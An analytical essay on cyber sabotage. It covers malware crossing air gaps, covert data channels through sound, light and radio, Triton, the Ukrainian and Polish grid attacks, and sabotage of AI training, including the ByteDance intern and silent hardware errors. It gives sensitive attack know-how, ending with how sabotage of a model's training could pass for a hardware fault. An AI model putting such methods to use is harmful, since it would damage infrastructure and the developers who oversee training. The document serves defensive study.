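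Attackers have also compromised drives designed to be safe. Kaspersky's *A new attack on secure USB drives* (2024) describes a drive that a government body in Southeast Asia had developed for moving files between computers in sensitive environments. Somebody had inserted malicious code into the drive's access software. The code stole files from the protected part of the drive and spread to other drives of the same type. Kaspersky had seen a similar attack the year before. Restricting staff to approved drives would not have prevented either attack.

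In one widely reported case, a group linked to China spied for nearly ten years on part of a large organisation's network that had no direct internet connection (Mitchell, 2026, *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*). The attackers took over web servers that faced the internet and moved from there through the internal network. The victim's network was probably not air-gapped in the strict sense, because other connected computers could reach it, though Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, calls it air-gapped. Its limited connectivity also hindered the defenders. The attackers had altered the software that checks passwords, and the security company Sygnia could not download clean copies directly to the affected machines. It had to match replacements to each machine and test them in a laboratory first, because a mistake could have locked out the administrators.

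### The attempt on North Korea

In May 2015 Reuters reported that the United States had tried and failed to sabotage North Korea's nuclear weapons programme with a version of Stuxnet. The attempt supposedly began at about the same time as the operation against Iran. An American intelligence source said that Stuxnet's developers had made a related virus that would activate when it found Korean-language settings on an infected computer (Reuters, in The Japan Times, 2015).

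IEEE Spectrum's *Stuxnet-Style Virus Failed to Infiltrate North Korea's Nuclear Program* reports that the attempt failed because agents could not get physical access to the isolated computers. Reuters' *US tried Stuxnet-style campaign against North Korea, but failed* (2015) suggests that the Americans probably tried to get in through technology suppliers from Pakistan, Iran and China. North Korea offered few other ways in, since people there need police permission even to own a computer (The Next Web, 2015).

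The language setting is odd because it would also match millions of computers in South Korea, an American ally, whereas Stuxnet's payload activated only where it found the equipment and labels of a particular plant. The setting may have been a first filter before more exact checks. The attackers may have known much less about the North Korean plants than about Natanz, or the source may have simplified the story.

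All these articles are based on the same Reuters report, so they do not confirm each other. They also disagree on how many people Reuters spoke to. IEEE Spectrum mentions several intelligence sources, while Hackett (2015), in *U.S. failed to sabotage North Korean nuclear program with Stuxnet-twin*, mentions one unnamed source. Reuters itself attributes its account of the failed campaign to "people familiar" with it and the detail about the language setting to a single source. The NSA declined to comment, and no researcher has published a sample of the virus. The report is plausible, since officials who want credit for their agency have little reason to invent a failure, but the evidence is far weaker than for Stuxnet.

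If the report is true, North Korea's isolation stopped the makers of Stuxnet, or people working closely with them. The air gap was only part of that isolation, because North Korea had cut off its people as well as its machines. At Natanz, the attackers could infect the computers of Iranian contractors. A company that disconnects its computers but still depends on outside engineers and suppliers is in much the same position as Natanz.

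### Signals through sound, light, heat and radio

Researchers have also found ways to get data out of an isolated computer without using a USB drive. Malware on the computer varies something physical, such as the speed of a fan, and a nearby device detects the changes and decodes them.

Schneier (2018), in *Jumping Air Gaps*, lists several examples from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The group has sent data through fan noise, small changes in air temperature and the blinking light of a hard drive, which a drone filmed from outside the window. It has also got data out of a computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure meant to block radio signals. *Mind The Gap* (2024), a survey of such methods, adds the mechanical sounds of an inkjet printer, which carried data up to four metres. *SmartAttack* (2025) uses a smartwatch to pick up ultrasound. The newest method,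 called SPECTER, uses changes in the power a computer supplies to its USB devices, including a charging phone. According to Ahmed (2026), in *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*, it also requires a computer the attacker has already compromised.

None of these methods can infect a clean computer, because they all rely on malware already there to produce the signal. A few can carry data between two isolated computers, for example by playing sound through one computer's loudspeaker and using the other's loudspeaker as a microphone, but both computers must already have malware.

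Some older equipment leaked secrets without any malicious code. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an American cipher machine gave off a burst of radio energy each time it encrypted a letter. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* describes how Bell's engineers then listened to a working army cipher centre from about 80 feet away and recovered roughly three quarters of its messages. American agencies still build their most secret rooms to contain such leaks, under the codename TEMPEST. Malware lets an attacker select what a machine transmits instead of relying on its accidental emissions.

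The data rates are low. *RAMBO* (2024) describes a method that produces radio signals from a computer's memory and sends hundreds of bits per second to a nearby receiver. Sending a megabyte would take nearly four and a half hours at 500 bits per second, or about 22 hours at 100. At the higher rate, a 16-character password would take about a quarter of a second, and a 100-gigabyte file, such as a large AI model, would take about 50 years.

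These methods are therefore best suited to stealing short secrets, such as passwords and encryption keys. Saboteurs have less need to get data out, though a slow channel could help them learn what equipment a site uses or whether the sabotage has worked.

ESET's 2021 study found no confirmed use of such a channel in a real attack. Some people had claimed to have seen one, but nobody had published an analysis that others could check. ESET therefore advises defenders to deal with USB drives first. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) argues that many secure sites forbid or restrict drives, and that attackers there might turn to physical signals instead. That is possible, but they would still need another way to get the malware in. The attackers in the GoldenJackal attacks and the North Korean campaign still used drives, which carry far more data than physical signals and need no receiver nearby.

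### How strong a barrier is isolation?

These cases don't show how often air gaps fail. ESET counted families of malware, and one family may have attacked a single network or dozens. The number of attempts is also unknown. Twenty known breaches would mean that air gaps work badly if attackers had tried 40 times, but quite well if they had tried 2,000 times.

Undiscovered breaches make air gaps look stronger than they are. Antivirus companies find much new malware through reports that their products send from customers' computers, but isolated computers send no such reports. ESET says that several of the 17 families were active for many years before anyone exposed them. Even after discovery, part of an operation may remain unknown. Schneier reports in *Ramsay Malware* that ESET could not determine how the operators of Ramsay, a family found in 2020, got their stolen files out.

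Sabotage is probably even more underrepresented than espionage among known malware. Stolen files usually pass through a connected computer, where security products may detect the theft, whereas sabotage code can stay on the isolated side permanently, and the victim may blame the damage on faulty equipment. That nearly all known malware families were built for spying is therefore weak evidence that sabotage is rare.

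The lack of records of failed attempts, by contrast, makes air gaps look weaker. An attacker has no reason to announce a failure, and the network's owner may never learn that anyone tried. The North Korean case is known only because somebody talked to a reporter. Attackers who looked at an isolated network and chose an easier target leave no trace.

Despite these gaps, the documented breaches show that determined groups can cross an air gap and have done so repeatedly with a simple method. ESET places all the groups behind the 17 families among the most persistent and capable attackers. Ordinary criminals may stay away because they can't breach isolated systems, or because they can make money more easily elsewhere.

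The protection an air gap gives depends largely on what people carry across it. In November 2026 the head of the Indian Air Force said that nobody could cyberattack its networks because they were air-gapped, and that the threat now came from insiders. But in most of the cases above, the person who carried in the malware could have been loyal.

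## Ukraine's grid and the Triton attack: plants reached through network links

An attacker with a network connection into a plant can look around, try things out and correct mistakes while the attack is under way. Stuxnet's makers could not count on such a connection. Attackers had live connections when they caused two power cuts in Ukraine, when they targeted the safety systems of a Saudi refinery with malware called Triton, and when they carried out a wave of attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025. The owners had partly separated their control equipment from the internet, but traffic could still get through. This made entry much easier than at Natanz, but it did not make lasting damage much easier to cause. As far as anyone knows, none of these attacks wrecked the machinery that the controllers ran.

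### Triton and the refinery's safety controllers

Refineries handle flammable and poisonous materials, so they have a second set of controllers for safety alone. According to Infosec Institute's *Triton Malware Hits Critical Infrastructure in Saudi Arabia*, a safety controller monitors the process and, if the readings suggest danger, returns it to a safe state or shuts it down. The safety controller does not run the process, so if attackers disable it, the plant keeps working and the staff may not notice until something else goes wrong.

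Triton, used in 2017, was the first known malware to attack a safety controller directly. Press reports identify the target as Petro Rabigh, a refinery complex on the Red Sea coast. The American charges don't name the plant, but Hart Energy reports that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia.

Security companies traced the intruders' activity in the plant's systems back to 2014, according to Purdue University. The intruders moved from the office network into the plant network, according to Urgent Communications' *Indictment of Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm*. The security company FireEye, whose Mandiant team investigated the attack, said the intruders then gained remote access to the engineering workstation for the safety controllers and could reprogram the controllers from there, as reported in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety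 System in Critical Infrastructure*.

One obstacle was that some of the controllers accepted new code only after somebody had turned a physical key to "program". According to Dark Reading, others were already in program mode, though it is unclear how many. The intruders found one of these, which was connected to the sulphur recovery and burner management equipment, and installed an early version of Triton on it. Within minutes, the safety system detected the problem and shut the refinery down.

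Several weeks later, the intruders were still active, collecting passwords from a server that stored the plant's readings. The staff had evidently not traced the first shutdown to them, so they seem to have mistaken the attack for a fault, although nobody had designed it to look like one.

A second shutdown followed, apparently the one that E&E News's *The inside story of the world's most dangerous malware* (2019) dates to the evening of 4 August 2017. Two emergency systems took part of the complex offline, while the engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. Unlike the screens at Natanz, theirs may have been accurate, because the process was probably running normally. Mandiant traced the shutdown to the safety controllers, which run the same program on redundant processors and stopped the process when the code on those processors failed a comparison.

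The plant shut down because its safety controllers were built to stop the process whenever they detected a fault in their own operation. Triton's code evidently did not match across the controllers' processors, and that mistake exposed it. A similar comparison between infected machines would not have caught fast16, which made them all wrong in the same way.

Prosecutors say the attackers built Triton to stop the safety systems from working, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby (quoted in TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks*). That is a reasonable interpretation, since Triton could reprogram safety controllers. But to cause such harm, someone would also have had to drive the process into a dangerous state. The shutdowns were almost certainly unintended, because the attackers lost access they had built up over years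 and gained only a short stoppage.

### Who made Triton

Many people at first suspected Iran because of its conflict with Saudi Arabia, but in October 2018 FireEye pointed to Russia. The title of its report, which Haji lists in *Triton (2017)*, claims that a laboratory owned by the Russian government "most likely built" intrusion tools for the attackers. TechTarget summarises FireEye's finding more broadly, saying that the laboratory wrote Triton and carried out the attack.

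The institute is affiliated with the Russian defence ministry. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned it for its part in building Triton, according to E&E News' *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz*. In March 2022 the US Department of Justice unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, and unnamed accomplices. Prosecutors also allege that in 2018 the group studied similar refineries in the United States and tried, without success, to hack the company that owned them.

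Private investigators and two US departments have named the same institute, so Russian authorship is probable. But they may have relied on some of the same evidence, and no court can test the case against Gladkikh while he remains out of reach. The State Department was offering $10 million for information about him.

### The Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016

The attackers in Ukraine did cut off the electricity their targets were supplying. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* reconstructs both power cuts from forensic reports and interviews in Ukraine, and attributes them to Sandworm, a hacking group believed to belong to Russian military intelligence.

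The first operation began in May 2014, when the hackers emailed employees of energy companies a malicious attachment about Ukraine's railways, and somebody opened it. The hackers needed about five more months to get from the office computers to the control systems, and another 14 to learn how to operate them. On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, they entered commands by hand and disconnected about 30 substations. They also flooded the companies' telephone lines with calls. Ninety minutes later, they deleted the data on the affected computers to hinder recovery.

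About 230,000 people lost power for up to six hours. All the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none had acted on it. Maschmeyer concludes that the hackers kept their access mainly through luck.

A year later, the group attacked a single substation near Kyiv, this time with malware that could issue commands by itself. The power went out shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016 and was fully back after 75 minutes.

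| | December 2015 | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 19 months | 12 months more |
| Sites | about 30 substations | one substation |
| Affected | 230,000 people | a load equal to the average use of about 600,000 households |
| Duration | up to 6 hours | 75 minutes |
| Recovery | manual control | manual control |

Maschmeyer judges the second power cut less intense than the first. It was shorter, but more energy was probably lost. He puts the first cut at 0.015 percent of Ukraine's daily consumption, or roughly 60 megawatt-hours. The second removed 203 megawatts for at most an hour and a quarter, or up to 250 megawatt-hours. Its timing reduced the harm, because most people were asleep and most businesses were closed.

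The 2016 attack did far less damage than its malware could have done. The industrial security company Dragos thought the malware could attack several sites at once and cause a few days of outages. The malware also had a component to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when they detect a dangerous fault. A grid still works without them, but the next fault can destroy equipment that would take a long time to replace. The component failed because the hackers had misunderstood how the relays read network addresses, so the relays could not interpret their commands.

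The attackers may have wanted less than this. Dragos called the attack "more of a proof of concept", and if it was a test, a short power cut did not make it a failure. Maschmeyer objects that nobody spends years on a capability and then reveals it to the victims to see whether it works. He adds that Sandworm had not used the tools again by the time he wrote. His first point is persuasive, but a group that expects to lose its access might use unfinished tools anyway. Either way, the attackers made a mistake with the relay commands, because even in a test the commands had to reach the relays.

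### Recovery by hand

Both times, Ukrainian staff restored power by switching to manual control. This worked because the attackers had opened switches without breaking them, and people can close a switch by hand without the computers that normally operate it. Deleting the data on those computers therefore did little to prolong the first outage. The second recovery was faster, and Maschmeyer thinks the grid company had learned from the first attack.

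Manual operation needs trained staff who can reach the equipment, and a process slow enough for them to handle. Electrical switching is slow enough, but many industrial processes that adjust themselves several times a second are not. The control systems that cool and power data centres raise the same question of whether staff could take over by hand.

Manual recovery also requires working equipment. If the hackers had disabled the protective relays in 2016, staff would have reconnected the grid without protection, and the recovery could have caused the damage. Operators must also know that they cannot trust the automatic controls. At Natanz, they had no reason to switch to manual control because their screens showed the plant running normally.

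### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snow and frost, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident response team, compares the attacks to arson.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers got in through firewalls that accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password. They then disabled the controllers that the grid operator uses to monitor and direct each site, in many cases by logging in with the manufacturer's default password. The operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska, the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

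The attackers had prepared longer at the large heat plant, where the first suspicious activity dates from March 2025. They tried to destroy the data on its computers with a wiper, a program that overwrites and deletes files. Security software detected the wiper altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a slightly changed version the same day, which also failed. Stuxnet's makers could not have retried within hours of a failure.

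Officials described the danger in stronger terms. A senior minister said almost 500,000 people came close to a "blackout", and ComplexDiscovery reports a British assessment that about 500,000 could have lost electricity. CERT Polska gives a similar figure, but for the customers who get heat from the large plant. Its report describes an attempt to destroy data there but does not establish that a successful attack would have stopped the plant from heating homes.

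### The second heat plant

In August 2026 CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* revealed another attack from the same morning, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Here the attackers did interrupt an industrial process, by stopping the controllers of a steam turbine and of the water treatment system and locking them with a new password.

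The attackers reached the heat plant from a wind farm. Wind farms often communicate with the grid operator over a private mobile network, which the industry tends to regard as closed to outsiders. The operator had protected its own systems by allowing only a simple serial connection to the farm's controller, but it had no rule about who could administer the router that linked the farm to the mobile network. The attackers took over that router, searched the private network and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password and was connected to the plant's control network.

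The two sites had no relationship beyond using the same mobile network. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route. It found that many Polish organisations had also set up their private networks to let any device contact any other, and it believes this is common abroad. An owner who checked every internet connection could still have missed this route.

The staff began recovery at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat. The reset also erased the controllers' logs. The attackers destroyed more evidence on their way out, including the device they had entered through. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* says investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router's old software kept its log through a reset.

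### Who attacked Poland

CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers largely matched those of a group that other researchers link to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Until then, nobody had publicly attributed a destructive attack to this group. The wiper shared some features with Sandworm's tools, but too few to show that Sandworm took part. A second wiper, used at the manufacturing company, did not help identify the attackers because a language model had probably written most of it.

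Dragos attributed the attack with medium confidence to Electrum, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-affiliated Electrum hackers linked to cyberattack on Polish power grid*. Electrum is another name for Sandworm. In July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed the FSB's signals intelligence arm, as The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports. The dispute is therefore only about which Russian service was responsible. CERT Polska did not say who attacked the second heat plant, but the attackers reached it through one of the wind farms hit the same day, so they were very probably the same people.

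### Meant to be noticed, or meant to look like a fault

Maschmeyer distinguishes hiding who is acting from hiding that anyone is acting at all. Attackers who want their work to be noticed, or don't mind, need to hide that an attack is under way only until it takes effect. Once the hackers had cut Ukraine's power in 2015, they gave up any pretence that it was an ordinary fault. The Polish wiper made no effort to hide from antivirus software. Covert sabotage like Stuxnet has to stay undetected for as long as the operation lasts.

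The second Polish heat plant mistook the attack for a contractor's error, although the attackers had apparently not tried to make it look like an accident. They locked the controllers, which does not look much like an accident, and erasing their traces hid their route more than the attack itself. But contractors were doing maintenance that week, so the plant blamed them and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the other attacks. If this had been the only one, it might still be recorded as a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska therefore wants plants to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

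Triton is harder to classify. If the attackers had disabled the safety controllers and the refinery had then exploded, the disaster would at first have looked like an industrial accident. The attackers may have wanted that, or they may have wanted Saudi Arabia to know it was under attack.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer argues that attackers who secretly exploit other people's systems must trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed depends on the time from the start of the operation to its effect. Intensity combines the severity of harm to each target with the number of targets. Control is the attackers' hold over the system and over the effect, including any harm to bystanders.

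Attackers who gain speed, a bigger effect or more control tend to lose some of the other two. Attackers in a hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. A bigger effect requires wider or deeper access, which raises the risk of discovery. More control requires longer preparation and usually means limiting the effect.

His best evidence is a pair of Sandworm attacks that used largely the same code against ordinary computers. The 2017 worm NotPetya took six months to prepare. It disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine, but also spread to 65 countries, including Russia. Its successor, BadRabbit, took 12 months to prepare, did not spread by itself, and hit only about 200 targets. The greater control came with less speed and intensity, which fits his theory. Yet 65 percent of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which is strange for a Russian operation with improved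 control.

The power cuts support the theory less clearly. Maschmeyer counts 31 months of preparation for the 2016 attack because he includes the 19 months before the first one. If only the additional work counts, the 2016 attack took 12 months, making it faster than the first even though it was more ambitious. He also measures control partly by whether the effect occurred and how soon the victim reversed it. A failed operation therefore scores low on control almost by definition, and a quick response by the victim's staff can lower the attackers' score.

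His sample did not include Triton or the Polish attacks. The intruders at the refinery sought a very dangerous capability, had years of access and still lost control of the outcome, which fits his claim that greater intensity reduces both speed and control. At the second Polish heat plant, the attackers struck 11 days after they began searching the private network and caused a brief stoppage. That also fits his claim, but it shows how quickly attackers can achieve a modest effect when a plant uses standard controllers and default passwords.

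Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer's verdict of "limited utility" leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replies that the trade-offs apply wherever an operation relies on secret exploitation, and that cyber operations become less attractive as the goal becomes more important and urgent. An article in War on the Rocks accepts the trade-off but attributes much of US Cyber Command's slowness to an organisation inherited from an intelligence agency used to working over months and years. If that is right, some of the delay in the known cases may come from how the attackers' agencies work, and a differently organised attacker could be faster.

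Maschmeyer treats Stuxnet as an extreme case of a slow operation, with five years of development. By his definition of speed, the known dates suggest only about two years, though the work may have begun earlier. Five years is closer to the time until the worm's discovery, which includes the years it spent doing damage.

Stuxnet's makers also chose slow wear over more intense damage, which gave them enough control to stay hidden for years. They lost much of that control when they released versions that spread by themselves.

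## AI training: insider sabotage at ByteDance, silent hardware errors and poisoned data

In the best-known case of sabotage against AI training, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, used access the company had given him to interfere with his colleagues' training work in 2024. There is no public evidence that any state has secretly corrupted a model during training. Whether a state could do so and make the damage look accidental depends partly on how ordinary hardware errors affect a model, which engineers have recently begun to measure.

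### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance announced on 19 October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. The intern belonged to the team that develops the company's advertising technology, according to Chen in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. ByteDance said the incident had not affected its commercial projects, its online services or its large language models.

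Posts on Chinese social media had claimed that the intern disrupted a cluster of more than 8,000 accelerators (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic of training) and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, points out that ByteDance called this exaggerated but gave no figure of its own. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) nevertheless ran under a headline that gave a loss of $10 million as fact.

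A Beijing court accepted ByteDance's lawsuit against the former intern on 25 November 2024, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*. The company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that ByteDance accused him of tampering with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, and that it again described the target as a research project. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) calls a claim this large against an intern unusual. The claim is better evidence of the loss than the rumours are, because ByteDance had reasons to play down the damage in public but little reason to sue for only a ninth of what it lost.

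The court found a breach of contract but awarded much less, ordering him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) and forfeit his wages, according to 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, a report on a Chinese technology news site. ByteDance appealed, and the second court had not ruled by mid-October 2026.

By then the former intern, Tian Keyu, had raised nearly $30 million for his own AI company and given his account on a podcast. He said he had asked a GPT model to write a program that made another intern's program stop or hang, and had run it by hand about five times in ten days. He said he did this because the other intern kept stopping other people's programs and the managers did nothing. 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, a Taiwanese report based on Bloomberg's, says he wanted to free computing power for other researchers. He denies competing for it himself.

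Former colleagues answered with a long document, which 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) compares with his account. They say the interference lasted four months and affected two projects, one running on about a hundred accelerators and the other a strategically important video-generation project. The Chinese news site checked the document's three signatories and found that two were joint first authors of the video project, so they were in a position to know what happened but were also the injured party. ByteDance's own allegation of tampering in June and July falls between the two versions.

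By a rough calculation, a loss close to the $1.1 million that ByteDance claimed is plausible. A hundred accelerators running for four months provide about 290,000 accelerator-hours. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, wasting all of them would cost a little under $600,000, not counting staff time or the video project, whose size the reports don't give. A loss of $10 million would require a far larger disruption than even the colleagues' document describes.

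Tian says he stopped programs but did not falsify their results, so the case is quite different from fast16. The victims would have seen at once that their programs had stopped, but not why. If the interference lasted four months, the staff must have taken it for ordinary technical trouble for much of that time. The colleagues also say it affected some of the engineers who maintain the computing infrastructure, perhaps because they spent time looking for a fault.

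On 3 September 2024, another insider in Beijing, an engineer, used a still-active account to log in to a computer cluster that his department had vacated, and deleted the files of the company's games department with a single command. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that the deletion ran for 17 hours before anyone noticed, destroyed 89 terabytes and halted AI training there. Prosecutors concluded that he had wanted the storage space to run an acquaintance's models on the company's machines. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. Missing files, unlike a slightly worse model, are unmistakable, so the company knew what it had lost and could start restoring it.

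### How often the hardware fails

Hardware in large clusters fails often, even without sabotage. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* derives a failure rate from the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which used 16,384 accelerators for 54 days and had 419 failures. That is one failure per 2,100 accelerator-days (about 880,000 accelerator-days divided by 419), or roughly one per 50,000 accelerator-hours. At that rate, a single accelerator would run for almost six years between failures on average, but a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every half hour.

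Most of these failures are obvious because a machine crashes or stops responding. Silent data corruption, in which hardware gives a wrong result without an error message, is much rarer. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions of the same training run to it, and that Google estimated it occurred every week or two during Gemini training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million accelerator-hours at ByteDance. The rates are therefore one incident per 3.5 million accelerator-hours at Meta and one per 1.9 million at ByteDance. The table applies these rates to clusters of different sizes.

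| Accelerators | Time between failures of any kind | Between silent errors, at Meta's rate | Between silent errors, at ByteDance's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 9 days | 5 days |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 35 hours | 19 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 3.5 hours | 2 hours |

The true rates are probably higher, because both companies could count only the errors they found, and Meta counted only those that interrupted training. The rate also depends on how long a cluster has been in use. ByteDance found 13 of its 18 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second, after it had removed the faulty chips.

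Developers protect themselves against crashes by saving the state of the model at intervals, as a checkpoint from which they can restart. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means losing more work in each crash. Epoch AI expresses the share of time lost as

L = c/t + gλt/2

where c is the time it takes to save, t the interval between checkpoints, g the number of accelerators and λ the failure rate of each one. The first term is the cost of saving. The second is the cost of crashes, each of which destroys half an interval's work on average. The loss is smallest when t = √(2c/gλ). For Meta's run, with 2.5 seconds per checkpoint, the best interval was about four minutes and the loss about 2 percent. With 100,000 accelerators and the same saving time, the formula gives a checkpoint every 95 seconds and a loss of about 5 percent.

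The formula leaves out restart time, which Epoch AI roughly estimates at five minutes for Meta's run. With a crash every half hour, restarts of that length would take up another sixth of the time. Epoch AI therefore looks at faster methods, in which accelerators keep copies of each other's data in memory and a spare machine uses those copies to take over. It concludes that hardware failures won't limit the size of training runs.

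Checkpoints only help against failures that somebody notices. After a silent error, the cluster saves the corrupted model as usual, and restarting from that checkpoint reloads the corruption.

### What silent errors do to a model

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. In each training step, the cluster runs text through the model and calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. It then works backwards through the model to calculate the gradient, which shows how each weight should change to reduce the loss. The accelerators pool their gradients before they change the weights, so a wrong number on one accelerator can affect every copy of the model.

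In a study published in 2025, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they produced silent errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, keeping the data and the calculations in the same order. Healthy machines produced identical results under these conditions, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

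On the worst machine, nearly 3 percent of the values in one part of the model were wrong, while three machines made no errors in that test. Some wrong values were more than a hundred times too large. Even so, the errors in a single step never changed the gradient by more than 5.1 percent of its size.

The researchers then let the errors accumulate while they trained models from scratch. The loss on the faulty machines looked the same as on the healthy ones, but the weights slowly drifted apart. They drifted at similar speeds on most machines, however many errors each machine made. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only pushed the training onto a different path, and that normal training then carried the models further apart. A model that ends up with different weights is not necessarily worse.

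They also trained a finished model further on six sets of exam questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from healthy ones, and the answers differed no more than they did when the researchers shuffled the training data. On one set, the model from the healthy machine scored 83.8 percent, a reshuffled run scored 86.3, and the machine with the largest gradient errors produced the best model, at 87.1.

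On another set of questions, the loss on one faulty machine jumped shortly before the end of training, and the model answered none correctly, while its counterpart trained on a healthy machine answered 91 percent correctly. The loss also jumped on some other machines, but early enough for the model to recover.

These experiments used one machine at a time and fairly short runs. In a real cluster, a faulty machine contributes only a small part of each gradient, so a modest error would matter less, though a very large one could still outweigh the contributions of all the other machines.

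Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, instead put errors into healthy hardware on purpose. This let them control how often and where the errors occurred, but made the tests less realistic. They trained three small models, with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, on a single accelerator.

Most of the errors hardly affected the loss. The harmful ones changed a number's order of magnitude, and they did the most damage in the backward calculation, where they feed directly into the weights. Errors also did more damage when they were more frequent. With one damaging kind of error, the smallest model ended a short run with a loss of 7.38 when the error occurred at every step, 4.77 at one step in ten, and 4.33 at one in a hundred. At one in a thousand, the loss was 4.30, the same as without errors.

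In longer runs with a fault about once every hundred steps, models trained for 10,000 steps were only as good as undisturbed models trained for 6,000 to 7,000. The researchers describe these experiments as stress tests, in which they used the most damaging faults they had found and made them far more common than in practice. At the rates that Meta and ByteDance observed, most silent errors probably have no noticeable effect on the finished model, and the main danger is a rare error large enough to destabilise training.

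### How engineers catch the errors

The simplest test is to do a calculation twice. To save computation, Altenbernd and colleagues repeat a training step only when the weights suddenly change by an unusual amount. If a passing hardware error caused the jump, the repeat gives a different result, and training continues from the correct one. The method slowed training by about 1 percent, and the final loss in all three models matched that of undisturbed runs. However, the researchers switched off the faults during the repeats, so the results show how well the method works when the repeated step is free of errors.

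ByteDance uses a more elaborate system called AEGIS, which Lei and colleagues describe. It runs lightweight checks during training. When a check flags a possible error, AEGIS confirms it at times when the accelerator would otherwise be idle.

One of the checks that need little computation uses a property of matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of training. If table A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and table B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The same sums can be found with less calculation by first adding up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15. Multiplying A by those two numbers then gives 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93. If the hardware had returned 23 instead of 22, the first row of the product would add up to 42 instead of 41, revealing the error.

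In practice the sums never match exactly, because training uses rounded numbers to save time and memory. The rounding differences can be larger than the errors engineers are looking for. Lei and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the results inside the chip, before it rounds them. Rounding may help explain why Ma and colleagues had little success with a similar check. It raised frequent alarms on only one of their 15 machines, though Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that most of those machines made their errors in operations the check didn't cover.

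The other check adds even less overhead. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the two versions, which should be identical. It found 12 of the 18 incidents this way.

Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure. The other 15 would have gone unnoticed without the system, which slowed training by less than 1 percent. Lei and colleagues also ran the chip maker's diagnostic tests on eight machines with known silent errors, and the tests identified only two. AEGIS identified all eight, but the comparison is biased in its favor if AEGIS had exposed most of those machines in the first place. Over the whole period, other methods found one faulty accelerator that AEGIS had missed, which is a fairer measure of its performance.

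Faults of this kind are hard to reproduce. On one accelerator that had already made silent errors, the engineers trained the same small model 50 times, and only one run gave a different result. Another accelerator passed every test after a reboot and failed again a month later. An operator can therefore have good reason to distrust a machine that passes its tests.

### Could sabotage pass for a fault?

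Frequent failures may make sabotage easier to hide. A team that deals with a failure every half hour can't investigate each one as a possible crime, and will usually replace the machine and carry on. By contrast, staff at the second Polish heat plant blamed a contractor after a single unexplained stoppage.

Developers also have trouble knowing how good a new model should be. The engineers at Natanz knew roughly how much enriched uranium a centrifuge should produce, but the developers have no such figure because nobody has trained that model before. They can train smaller models and extrapolate, but the forecast has a margin of error, and test scores vary by chance. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, shuffling the data changed one score by 2.5 points. A developer who found the finished model slightly disappointing would have many innocent explanations to consider before suspecting sabotage.

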